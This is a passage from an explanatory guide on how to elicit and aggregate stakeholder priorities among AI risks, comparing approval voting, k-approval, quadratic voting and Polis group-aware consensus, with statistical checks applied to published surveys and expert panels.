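# How to elicit stakeholder priorities among AI risks when simple voting does not tell them apart

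## What it means to ask stakeholders for priorities among AI risks

Eliciting stakeholder priorities among AI risks means asking people which possible harms from AI deserve attention first, and combining their answers into a result that someone can act on. The harms range from discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons and systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) counts everyone an AI system affects as a stakeholder, which often includes the general public. When asked about a list of such harms, most people say that nearly all of them matter. That answer may be honest, but it is little help to a company that has twenty candidates for new safety tests and the staff to build only five this year.

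### Who asks, who answers and what for

Developers ask stakeholders for their priorities because they have to decide how their models behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank four candidate answers to each of a series of contentious prompts. OpenAI compared those rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It adopted some of the changes the comparison suggested, put off others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Two years earlier, it had agreed to respond to a public ranking of AI concerns, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). The organisers of that ranking wanted to know which risks to build tests for.

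Governments consult the public before they legislate or spend. In October 2025, Canada's federal innovation department, ISED, asked about the country's next AI strategy, including investment and computing infrastructure as well as safety, and heard from more than 11,000 people. ISED held a narrower consultation from July to September 2026. Its *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) named five areas where the government might act, including labels for AI-generated content and the tracking of serious incidents. The organisers of the 2025 Paris summit on AI also consulted the public and civil society beforehand, and the co-chairs of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for July 2026, invited written submissions.

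Researchers also run such exercises, often with specialists as respondents. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to see whether the public debate and the companies' priorities matched researchers' own views. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* drew on 272 experts and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their judgements after seeing the group's.

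What the answers show depends a good deal on which of these groups gives them. A representative sample, recruited to match the population on traits such as age and income, supports claims about that population, but a sample of volunteers does not. In Canada's 2025 consultation, 35% of respondents came from information technology and cybersecurity, and another ten thousand volunteers of the same kind would not have corrected the imbalance. Civil society organisations know the subject better than most citizens, and Bachmann and colleagues suggest that they can stand in for the public where a choice is technical, but somebody must then decide whether a federation with a million members counts for more than a three-person office. Experts may be better placed to judge how likely a harm is, but they have no special authority on how much of it other people should accept.

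The decisions at stake are just as varied. A developer may want to know which risks to test for or which principles to train into a model. A government may want to know what to regulate, and a funder may want to know what to fund. Bachmann and colleagues identify points throughout a system's development where stakeholders could have a say, from deciding whether to build it, to choosing data and training objectives, to deciding whether to release it.

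### Participatory alignment and participatory governance

Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour fit human values and intentions. In participatory alignment, people outside the company developing the system help decide which values those are. One method uses a "constitution", a plain-text set of principles that developers train a model to follow. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), members of the public proposed and voted on principles through Polis, an online deliberation platform, and the researchers trained a language model on the result. In *Living constitutions* (2026), Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues propose keeping such a document open to revision and marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that lasting disagreements stay in the text along with the minority's wording.

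Participatory governance is wider, because the public takes part in shaping the laws, standards and institutions that surround AI, whether or not any model changes as a result. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks the leaders of those institutions to create "docking points", places in their procedures where they hear and consider the conclusions of citizens' deliberations.

Exercises also differ in how much power participants hold. To describe this, Beltoft and colleagues use the ladder that Sherry Arnstein drew up in 1969 for citizen participation in general. At the bottom, officials stage participation to justify a decision they have already made. In the middle, they inform or consult people but have no duty to act on what they hear. At the top, they share power or hand it over. Most exercises on AI risk sit in the middle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that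 touches on these exercises, says that democratic control of alignment does not seem to have been "meaningfully adopted", even though large AI companies have explored it. OpenAI's changes to its Model Spec are a partial counterexample, but the company made the final decision on each change through internal review.

### Concerns and priorities

A concern is a harm that worries someone, and people can have any number of concerns at once. A priority is a harm that someone wants dealt with before another, even if that means doing less about the other, so naming a priority requires comparing harms.

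Two American polls show that many people can be concerned about AI while few name it as the country's most important problem. In June 2026, 52% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Gallup (2026) asked Americans each month to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. From January to July, the category "Advancement of computers/technology" never rose above 1%. The comparison is rough because Gallup's category covers technology in general, and a person who fears losing a job to AI may have answered "unemployment", which drew between 1% and 3%. Even if all the answers in both categories had been about AI, their total would be far below 52%.

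A sensible order of work depends both on how severe experts judge each risk to be and on how much of it would remain after a reasonable effort to reduce it. MIT's panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, where catastrophic meant harm on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. That threshold does little to narrow the list. The panel also judged what would remain if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, and five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Only the first three were also among the five risks that the panel expected to do the most severe harm if nothing changed. The two lists use different measures, so they need not match, but the difference matters to anyone deciding how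 to spend a budget.

### Ballots, rules and four methods

A ballot is the form in which a participant answers, such as ticks, a ranking or an allocation of credits. An aggregation rule is the calculation that turns all the ballots into one result. In social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, the rule is a function f that takes the ballots P₁, …, Pₙ of n people and gives the result f(P₁, …, Pₙ).

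The same ballots can produce different winners depending on how they are counted. Suppose five people rank three risks. Three of them put fraud first, cyberattacks second and bias third, and the other two put cyberattacks first, bias second and fraud third. Fraud wins by three to two if only first places count. The Borda score is a risk's average points per person, with two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Cyberattacks win on this measure with 1.4, ahead of fraud with 1.2 and bias with 0.4.

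An exercise can have a ballot but no visible aggregation rule. Canada's government received 64,600 answers to the 26 questions in its 2025 AI consultation and, as the law professor Michael Geist (2026) recounts, used several language models to sort them into themes. The official report stated that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract AI talent. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* reported that a reader could not tell who held that view, or how many did. For a later article, *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, the technology news outlet counted keywords in the submissions and asked the minister's office how the government had weighted the responses. The spokesperson did not comment on that point. The weights are part of the aggregation rule, and Bachmann and colleagues argue that they should be chosen democratically.

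What follows mostly concerns four methods, each of which combines a type of ballot with a way of counting the responses. In approval voting, each participant marks every option they support, and the organisers rank the options by their share of marks. A variant called k-approval lets each participant mark at most k options.

In quadratic voting, each participant gets a fixed number of credits, and casting v votes on one option uses v² credits. With 100 credits, a person can cast ten votes on one risk or five on each of four risks.

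In pairwise comparison, participants repeatedly choose between two options. A formula then combines everyone's choices into a ranking.

In participatory budgeting, participants help choose which projects to fund from a fixed budget. One common ballot, the knapsack ballot, lets each person pick any set of projects whose total cost fits the budget.

Credit voting, pairwise comparison and knapsack voting all impose a forced choice, meaning that participants can support one option more only by supporting another less. Plain approval voting does not, because participants can tick an extra option without reducing their support for the others.

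### How much people care

Preference intensity is how much a person cares about an option, as distinct from whether they favour it. If 60 people mildly prefer that a regulator start with deepfakes and 40 desperately want it to start with biased hiring software, deepfakes win a head count. Many people feel that this misses something, especially if the 40 are the people the software turns down. Bachmann and colleagues think a collective procedure should ideally take intensity into account in such cases, where some stakeholders are more affected than others.

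Intensity of preference makes sense within one person, since someone who would give up two protections to get a third plainly cares more about the third. But there is no agreed unit for comparing how strongly different people care, and economists have argued since the 1930s over whether such comparisons are factual claims or moral judgements.

Suppose Ana values action on fraud at 2 and action on bias at 1, while Ben values them at 1 and 3. Added together, bias wins by 4 to 3. But 6 and 3 describe Ana's choices equally well, since she still values fraud twice as much as bias. With those numbers, fraud wins by 7 to 6. An observer can't tell from Ana's behaviour which pair to use.

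A fixed budget of credits deals with this by giving everyone the same total to allocate, so Ana cannot inflate her numbers. But a person who worries intensely about every AI risk on the list then has no more say than one who has barely thought about any of them. Equal budgets are defensible as a rule of fairness, like one person, one vote, but they cannot measure who cares more overall because they assume that everyone cares equally.

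### Five tests of usable guidance

A ranking reported to two decimal places can still be useless to the person who has to act on it. Whether it offers guidance depends on five properties, and a method may well have only some of them.

Separation is how clearly a method tells options apart, beyond what sampling error would produce. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, a result of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so 81% support for one risk and 80% for another is not good evidence that the first is a higher priority. Actual polls have wider margins of error than the textbook formula gives. Gallup's July survey of 1,200 adults had a margin of 4 points after accounting for weighting, compared with at most 2.8 from the formula.

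Stability means that repeating the exercise produces the same order. A change can also reflect real events, which probably explain some of the fall in the share of Americans who named immigration as the top problem in Gallup's series, from 20% in February 2026 to 8% in May. A fair check therefore repeats the ballot within a short time or compares two random halves of one sample. The rule also needs checking when software applies it. OpenAI used a language model to apply its Model Spec to the answers that participants had ranked, and it warns that the results can change with the model used.

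Validity is harder to establish, at least in the demanding sense that an answer predicts what people do when they have to give something up, such as money, time, or earlier access to a useful product that needs extra testing. Surveys rarely include such a sacrifice. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged each behaviour without weighing one principle against another, such as freedom to request erotica against the safety of children. Someone who ranks privacy first and then hands over personal data for a small discount has not necessarily lied, but a developer would be unwise to build a product around the ranking alone.

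Resistance to manipulation concerns people who try to distort the result by misreporting their preferences, recruiting allies, answering many times or adding near-copies of a favourite option to the list. Beltoft and colleagues simulated bad actors with software agents and found that their proposed process stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as well-intentioned people held three quarters of the seats on the deliberating committee. Much of that protection comes from the committee, so an open online vote whose outcome nobody reviews would have to rely entirely on its ballot and voting rule.

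Priorities are more useful when they fit a decision that someone can make. They need to take the form that the decision requires. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of software that filters job applications. Choosing which few measures of bias it must pass requires a rule that selects a small set. Setting the highest tolerable level of bias requires a number, and a median works well because one extreme answer barely moves it. A ranking of general worries provides neither the set of measures nor the limit. The priorities also need to reach someone with the power to act on them. MIT's experts placed primary responsibility with the developers of general-purpose AI and with governments, regulators and standards bodies, which can do different things. If the public's top priority is the race between AI companies, a regulator or a group of governments may be able to respond to it, but the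 testing team at one of those companies cannot.

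## Why nearly every AI risk wins majority support

In autumn 2024, the French civic-technology company Make.org asked the public, "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?" The answers were to go to the working groups preparing the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Participants could write proposals and agree or disagree with other people's. The consultation drew 11,661 participants, 649 proposals and 121,325 votes.

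Make.org grouped the best-supported proposals into broader ideas. The four with the most agreement were monitoring the expansion of AI and better defining its role in society (86%), harmonising the ethics and global governance of AI (85%), using AI to safeguard democracies (84%) and strengthening the legal framework (81%). Participants could also mark a proposal as a favourite, which might have shown what they cared about most, but the favourite figures for these four ideas ranged only from 19% to 21%.

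Participants were willing to disagree with proposals. Agreement ranged from 28% to 53% on those that Make.org listed as most controversial. A proposal to ban AI outright drew 44% in favour and 38% against, and one to bring AI decision tools into hospital administration quickly, to save money, drew 28% in favour and 59% against. Few of the proposals that people disagreed with could reach the top of the results.

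The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* describes how the organisers combined this exercise with a consultation of more than 200 experts to arrive at five priority areas: global governance, safety standards, AI education, environmental sustainability and AI applications in the public interest. These priorities are sensible, but they would have seemed sensible even without the vote.

### Experts and polls show the same pattern

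*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of MIT's Delphi study, which ran in three rounds from September to November 2025. The 272 experts each judged the risks in their own fields. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual, and once assuming pragmatic precautions.

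These are the five risks with the highest mean severity if nothing changes:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Self-declared experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 80 |
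| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 71 |

The mean severity ratings of the first and fifth risks differ by 0.05. In the scenario with precautions, the mean severity of every risk was 0.36 to 0.53 lower, a difference at least seven times as large as the gap among these five. Even with precautions, the experts gave all 24 risks a chance of catastrophe above 5%, and the five that stayed above 10% were all at 11% or 12%.

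The table's third column separates the risks better than the second. A mean gives the same score to a harm that is certain to be "severe" (4) as to one with even chances of being "substantial" (3) or "catastrophic" (5). The middle of the scale evidently contributes a larger share of the score for false information than of the score for dangerous capabilities. The third column is therefore more useful to someone who mainly wants to prevent catastrophes.

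Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts to choose the risks that concerned them most, up to three of the 24. This method is called k-approval (here, k = 3). They didn't ask for a full ranking because people order the lower part of a long list erratically, and experts in a pilot found it artificial to rank beyond the top few. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and two risks at 21.6% each: dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer share a common set of facts.

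The limit lowered the scores considerably, but the highest-scoring risks remained close together. Competitive dynamics and false information dropped out of the top five, while overreliance on AI rose from twentieth by severity to eighth as a top concern. The two questions also differed in scope, because experts rated severity only in their own fields but could name any risk as a top concern.

Ratings bunch together in polls of the public too. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a survey that asked US adults how important various aims should be in their government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 rated keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also gave this rating to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. Only promoting innovation,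 at about half, and competing with China, at slightly less, were clearly lower. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives a sample of 2,140 and a margin of error of 2.9 points, which is too wide to rank human control against protecting workers if they are only a point or two apart.

Levels of concern about different AI risks are also close together outside the United States. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a 2023 survey in which cybersecurity was the top worry worldwide, followed closely by manipulation, loss of privacy, job losses, system failure and the erosion of human rights.

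### Where the bunching comes from

Nearly every AI risk wins majority support partly because people can agree with as many items on an approval ballot as they like. If the same people had judged Make.org's first and fourth ideas, which got 86% and 81% agreement, at least 67% of them would have agreed with both (86 + 81 − 100). Their answers would not help rank the two ideas, so the difference would depend entirely on at most a third of the people. Quadratic voting, in which each vote uses up some of a person's limited credits, is one proposed remedy.

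Mentioning a trade-off in the question may not be enough. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 91% of Americans considered it important to establish guardrails for AI. When the pollsters asked about independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development", 86% still supported them. Respondents may have been sincere, but most of them would hardly notice slower development, or would even welcome it.

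Pollsters make levels of concern about different risks look even more alike when they merge answers. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but that figure combines 38% who were very concerned with 35% who were somewhat concerned. Two risks could have the same total even if far more people were very concerned about one than the other.

Organisers also filter their lists before anyone sees them. The 24 categories in the Delphi study condense 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, and researchers seldom write down risks they consider trivial. Make.org filtered more strongly, because it built its leading ideas from proposals that had already done well in the vote, which guaranteed high scores. Some of the winning proposals probably also scored well partly because they happened to be shown to favourable voters, so their scores would tend to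 fall if a new group judged them.

The public can evidently tell worries apart when a survey's list is less uniform and includes one that many people do not share. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, but only 39.7% agreed that it would let people control nature in ways they shouldn't.

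Vague wording also raises support, since hardly anyone opposes "ethics" or "better regulation" until someone spells out what they require. The Taiwanese civic-technology project vTaiwan found this pattern when it gathered public views on AI. Its *Recursive Public* reports at least 70% agreement on 43 statements, with broad support for transparency and for dialogue among stakeholders. But a more detailed round revealed significant divisions over how to balance local laws and cultures against universal values.

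Vague wording does not guarantee agreement, though. Only 32% agreed with a very vague Make.org proposal to build confidence in AI and make it an ethical tool at everyone's service, and 53% disagreed. The reason may be that it promotes trust in AI, whereas three of the four leading ideas would increase control over it.

The way organisers summarise the votes can narrow the differences further. Make.org explains in *The Power of Consensus* that each idea usually stands for dozens or even hundreds of similar proposals, and averaging over so many pulls the results closer together. Make.org also says it wants to direct attention to what unites people. Group-aware consensus, a score that rewards support across opinion groups, has a similar purpose. That aim is reasonable for an organisation trying to mend a divided society, but it is close to the opposite of finding out what people would put first.

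Averages can also look alike because people disagree. If five experts rate weapons at 5 and job losses at 2, and five others do the reverse, both risks average 3.5 even though no expert rated them equally. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts differed sharply over how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. The researchers also warn that experts may be especially worried about their own fields. If the specialists on each risk rate it a little too high, every score rises and the differences between fields shrink.

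Finally, some of the risks may really matter equally, in which case close scores are correct. A developer can then choose among those risks by cost, or by how likely a safety test is to work, without overriding what stakeholders want. The Delphi study offers little help in judging what would work, as it did not ask which precautions would be effective.

### How to measure separation

A first check is the standard error, which estimates how much a result would vary from one random sample to another. For a share p among n people, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Make.org's 121,325 votes average about 187 per proposal. If 85% of 187 voters agree with a proposal, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/187), or about 2.6 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about 5 points either way.

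Comparing two proposals adds a second source of error. *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation* (Janssens and Van De Putte, 2026) notes that Make.org shows each user a small selection of proposals, which differs from user to user. The average participant cast about ten votes, so two proposals had largely different voters, and their variances (the squares of the standard errors) add up. For proposals at 86% and 81%, the standard error of the difference is 3.8 points, so the 5-point gap is only 1.3 standard errors. By convention, researchers look for a gap of about two standard errors before they call a difference real. Each proposal would need about 9,500 votes for a one-point gap, between 86% and 85%, to reach that level. All 649 proposals together would need more than six million votes, about fifty times what the consultation collected.

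The leading ideas rest on more votes than this because each pools many proposals. An idea that pooled 30 proposals with an average number of votes would have about 5,600 votes and a standard error of roughly half a percentage point. At that size, 86% would be clearly above 81%. But the result would also depend on which proposals the analysts grouped together, and formulas for sampling error don't account for that choice.

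The calculation changes when the same n people judge both options. Let pA be the share who choose option A, pB the share who choose option B, and pAB the share who choose both. Give each person +1 for choosing only A, −1 for choosing only B, and 0 for choosing both or neither. The average of these numbers is pA − pB. The average of their squares is the share of people who chose exactly one of the two, which is pA + pB − 2pAB. Subtracting the square of the average gives the variance for one person, and dividing by n gives the variance of the difference:

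[pA + pB − 2pAB − (pA − pB)²] / n

The square root is the standard error. People who choose both options reduce it, since they add no noise to the comparison.

Saeri and colleagues state that all 272 experts answered the question about their top concerns, but no whole number of people out of 272 comes to 21.6%. All five published shares fit 213 answers (57, 50, 47, 46 and 46 people), so 213 is the safer number to use. Weapons and cyberattacks then lead power centralisation by seven people, or 3.3 points. If experts chose the two risks independently, about 6% would have chosen both (pAB), and the standard error would be 4.2 points. If nobody chose both, it would be 4.9 points, so the lead is smaller than one standard error in both cases.

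Even the gap between first place and fifth, 5.2 points, is little more than one standard error on the same assumptions. It would reach two standard errors only if at least 36 of the 46 experts who named dangerous capabilities had also named weapons and cyberattacks. That much overlap would be surprising when each expert had only three choices from 24, but readers can check it because the study's data are public. The experts were not a random sample of their profession, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the formula gives.

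Two risks are not necessarily tied when their intervals overlap. In the severity table, the interval for dangerous capabilities starts at 16.9% and the one for false information ends at 18.1%, so the two overlap. But the estimates differ by 8.7 points, which is about 2.6 standard errors if we treat the two groups of experts as separate.

Comparing many risks also produces false differences by chance. A list of 24 risks has 276 pairs. If all 24 were tied and an analyst tested every pair at the usual 5% level, about 14 pairs would appear to differ. Reporting a leading group is usually more honest than ranking the risks from 1 to 24.

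Some aggregation rules include uncertainty in the score. *A Confidence-Adjusted Consensus Mechanism for Scalable Deliberative Decision-Making* proposes subtracting the standard error from average support before ranking the options. Applied to shares, the rule would score an option with 86% support from 100 people at 82.5 and one with 85% from 400 people at 83.2, so the second would win. This stops an option from leading because of a few enthusiastic votes. However, two options with similar support and many votes each would still have close scores, and the rule penalises late proposals that have had little time to collect votes.

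### When a ranking is an artefact

Forcing people to choose has the opposite danger, because it produces a ranking even when they have no preference. Suppose 1,000 people think fraud and bias are equally important, and a survey makes each of them pick one. If they all toss a coin, one risk will get more votes about 97% of the time, and a headline could truthfully report that lead even though nobody thinks that risk is more important.

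A limit on approvals has the same effect. If 213 people each picked three of 24 risks at random, each risk would average 12.5%, but chance would typically put the top risk at around 17% and the bottom one at around 8%. The experts' top five concerns each received at least 21.6%, well above what chance would produce. These five therefore stand out from the average risk, though their order is unclear.

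Surveys can at least let people decline to choose. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, humans using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm on their own. Humans worried 52% more and AI agents 33%, while 12% gave no opinion and 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) gave US adults two opposing statements, and 64% agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose while 36% agreed that it would help them find more. Those figures add up to 100%, so anyone who was undecided was counted on one side or the other.

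A split-half check tests whether an order is more than noise. The analyst divides the participants into two random halves, calculates the result for each, and repeats this many times. In the coin-tossing example, the same risk would lead in both halves only about half the time. If 55% of the population preferred to deal with fraud first, fraud would lead in both halves about 98% of the time.

For a longer list, the analyst can calculate the correlation r between the two halves' scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Each half has only half the data, so the usual estimate of the full sample's reliability is 2r/(1 + r). A correlation of 0.6, for example, gives a reliability of 0.75. With 24 options, random answers can occasionally produce a correlation of about 0.4, so a weak positive correlation is little evidence that the scores are reliable.

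A split-half check cannot detect an error that both halves share. If indifferent people tend to pick whatever comes first, the first item will win in both halves and the results will agree. Election studies cited by Janssens and Van De Putte suggest this is a real possibility, since candidates near the top of the ballot often gained votes. Varying the order shows whether it affects the result. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey about the information people follow, the pollsters randomised the items and gave half the sample the answer options in reverse. For the Delphi study's severity ratings, a split-half check would overstate reliability for another reason, because both halves had seen the same summaries of the panel's earlier answers.

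A retest puts the same question to the same people again, ideally in a different order and a few weeks later. The gap has to be long enough for them to forget their earlier answers. Some answers will repeat by chance. Someone who picks three of 24 risks at random both times will repeat an average of 0.375 risks (3 × 3/24), so a person who repeats two has probably expressed a real preference. The Delphi study's three rounds were not a retest, because the survey filled in each expert's earlier answers for them to keep or revise.

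But people can give the same answer twice and still not act on it. A behavioural check measures what they do when a choice has consequences. For example, researchers could give each participant a small sum of real money to divide between charities working on different AI risks, then compare the donations with the participants' stated priorities. The comparison would be imperfect because participants may favour the charity that seems best run.

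An easier method is to ask about risks without naming them. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) describes a survey in which participants rated their concern about 12 named risks. They also rated ten realistic applications for how risky each seemed and how willing they were to adopt it. A platform that ranks job applicants represented bias, and factory automation represented job displacement. If someone rates bias as a top concern but sees no danger in the hiring platform, they may have been reacting to the word "bias". However, willingness to adopt a system is only a stated intention, and someone who expects to benefit from the platform may accept it while sincerely worrying about its effects on others.

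## Approval voting and its variants

Approval voting is simple enough to run on paper. Participants only have to mark the options they support, and nobody has to rank anything.

*Approval Voting* (Brams and Fishburn, 1978) made the classic case for the method, using New York's 1970 US Senate race. The conservative James Buckley won with 39% because two more liberal candidates, Richard Ottinger (37%) and Charles Goodell (24%), split the rest of the vote. A majority almost certainly preferred either of them to Buckley. With approval ballots, many of their supporters could have marked both. The paper cites an estimate that Goodell, who came last, would then have won with about 59% approval, against about 55% for each of the others.

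Similar entries on a list of AI risks can split the vote. If the list contains deepfakes, election disinformation and AI-generated propaganda but only one entry on jobs, people who worry about false information will divide their votes among the first three when each person can choose only one risk. On an approval ballot, they can mark all three. Fishburn and Little (1988) compared approval voting with one-vote ballots in *An experiment in approval voting* and found that, wherever the winners differed, the approval winner had broader support.

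Brams and Fishburn also proved that honest voting is the best strategy for a voter who sorts the candidates into acceptable and unacceptable and is indifferent within each class. For this voter, marking all the acceptable candidates and no others is never worse than any other ballot, however everyone else votes. If all voters are like this, the winner is a candidate whom no rival would beat in a head-to-head majority vote. No other single-ballot method without rankings guarantees either result.

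The guarantees no longer hold when people draw finer distinctions. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to D could sensibly approve A alone, A and B, or A, B and C. In some situations, the voter does best by approving A and C but not B. The choice depends on how the voter expects others to vote.

### What a mark leaves out

Setting priorities requires knowing how people compare the options they support, but the guarantees assume that people see no difference between those options. Suppose someone's concern, on a scale of ten, is 9 for fraud, 6 for bias, 5 for deepfakes and 3 for job losses. If they approve every risk above 4, they mark fraud, bias and deepfakes. If they approve only those above 7, they mark fraud alone. The ballot does not record which threshold they used, and if they mark all three, fraud counts the same as deepfakes.

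Two people with identical worries can cast different ballots if they set different thresholds for selecting a risk. If a survey asks about "serious risks" instead of "risks", people may raise their thresholds, which would lower the share selecting each risk even though nobody has become less worried.

Someone who marks every AI risk on the list adds one to every total, which leaves the order unchanged. Brams and Fishburn point out that voting for every candidate has the same effect as abstaining. The people who worry most about all the risks therefore have the least influence on which one comes first.

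Readers of approval voting results may mistake broad support for strong support. Overton, Vosgerau and Evangelidis found that when people learn that 90% of poll respondents prefer one product to another, they assume that the average respondent likes it much more. The average difference in liking is probably small in most cases. An approval share of 90% could mislead readers in a similar way, because most of that support may be mild.

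### Limiting the number of marks

K-approval limits each participant to k marks, which forces them to leave some supported options out. Suppose 100 people consider four risks. Forty put weapons first, followed by fraud, privacy and bias. Thirty-five put bias first, followed by fraud, privacy and weapons. The other 25 put privacy first, followed by fraud, bias and weapons. If everyone uses all their marks, the totals depend heavily on k:

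| Marks allowed (k) | Weapons | Fraud | Privacy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 25 | 35 |
| 2 | 40 | 100 | 25 | 35 |
| 3 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The result depends on how many risks each person marks. If people mark only their first choice, weapons win even though 60 people rank them last, and fraud gets no votes even though it is everyone's second choice. If people mark their top two, everyone marks fraud and it wins. With three marks each, everyone also marks privacy, so it ties with fraud. With four, everyone marks all four risks, and the ballot no longer distinguishes between them.

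Real opinions are less tidy, but the choice of k involves the same trade-off. A low k leaves few votes per risk. If 240 people each mark one of 24 risks, the average risk gets ten marks, and chance alone could easily put one risk at 13 and another at 7. A higher k collects more marks from the same people, but the most popular risks again end up with similar totals. The limit of three in MIT's survey of experts was low enough to separate a leading group of risks from the rest, but it did not settle the order within that group.

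A reasonable starting value for k is the number of options the organiser can act on. A developer with the staff to build five safety tests could let each participant mark five, so that each ballot is a proposal for which five to build. Participatory budgeting often uses a similar ballot, with a cost attached to each project.

Limiting how many risks each person can mark brings back vote splitting. In an example adapted from Brams and Fishburn, one of 101 people supports action only on fraud, 50 only on bias, and 50 on fraud and cyberattacks equally. Approval voting gives fraud 51 marks and the other two risks 50 each. With one mark per person, fraud loses if at least two people in the last group choose cyberattacks, because it then gets at most 49 marks while bias keeps its 50. Brams and Fishburn prove that any limit that actually restricts voters can cause such a reversal.

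### Polis and group-aware consensus

Polis is software that essentially runs approval voting on hundreds of statements at once. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. Participants see short statements one at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They don't have to vote on every statement, and they can add their own for others to judge. The software chooses what to show next partly at random, favouring statements that are new, are gaining agreement or help reveal where a participant stands.

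Polis then sorts the participants into opinion groups. It records an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, reduces these votes to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike sit close together. A clustering algorithm then divides the participants into two to five groups, using whichever number separates them most cleanly.

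Group-aware consensus combines the groups' approval rates. If A people in a group agree with a statement and N people in that group vote on it, the software estimates the group's approval as

P = (A + 1) / (N + 2)

and multiplies the estimates for all G groups:

score = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_G

The added 1 and 2 give a statement with no votes an estimate of one half. N includes passes, so a person who is unsure lowers the score as much as one who objects.

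Multiplying the groups' levels of support protects small groups. For example, if 76 of the 80 people in one group and 10 of the 20 in another support a proposal, it scores 0.95 × 0.50, or 0.475, leaving out the added 1 and 2. A rival with 70% support in both groups scores higher, at 0.49, even though it has 70 supporters and the first proposal has 86. This effect is deliberate, and the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that even one small group can keep a statement from scoring highly if its members unite against it.

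The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. A statement with 90% approval in every group scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.59 with five. Scores from two exercises are therefore comparable only if the number of groups is the same. Taking the Gth root of the score, where G is the number of groups, would remove this dependence, giving 0.90 in all three cases.

It would not fix errors in how the software draws the boundaries. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, accepts in *Opinion Group* that there is no single right way to detect groups. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) tested group-aware consensus on approval ballots from 2,836 voters in the 2007 French presidential election. François Bayrou, a centrist whom 47% approved, came 11th of 12 candidates. He came first when the researchers replaced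 the single division of voters with one for each candidate, separating that candidate's supporters from everyone else, and averaged Bayrou's approval rates in the less favourable group of each division.

The standard score's ranking also deteriorated noticeably when Blair and colleagues hid more than half of the votes. When they also imitated the way Polis selects statements, the ranking from small amounts of data tended to run opposite to the ranking from the full ballots.

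Civic AI Conference's *Community Voices on AI* (2026) reports that 61 people at a meeting in Oxford cast 551 votes on 20 statements. Polis found three groups and broad consensus on 14 statements, ten of which had between 85% and 97% agreement. The average statement received about 28 votes, which gives a 90% result a margin of error of roughly 11 points. The order of those ten statements by agreement therefore means little.

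The statement that society should slow down on AI until it better understands the effects had 64% support overall. Support was 31% in one group, 79% in another and 100% in the third, which had only eight members. Multiplying the three group figures gives a score of 0.24. A statement with 63% support in every group would score 0.25. The score therefore barely distinguishes moderate support in every group from sharp disagreement between groups, so anyone using it also needs the group figures.

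### Collective Constitutional AI

The experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* went further than most approval voting exercises because the researchers trained a model on the result. The AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had produced nonsensical responses. The sample therefore represents Americans with some interest in generative AI.

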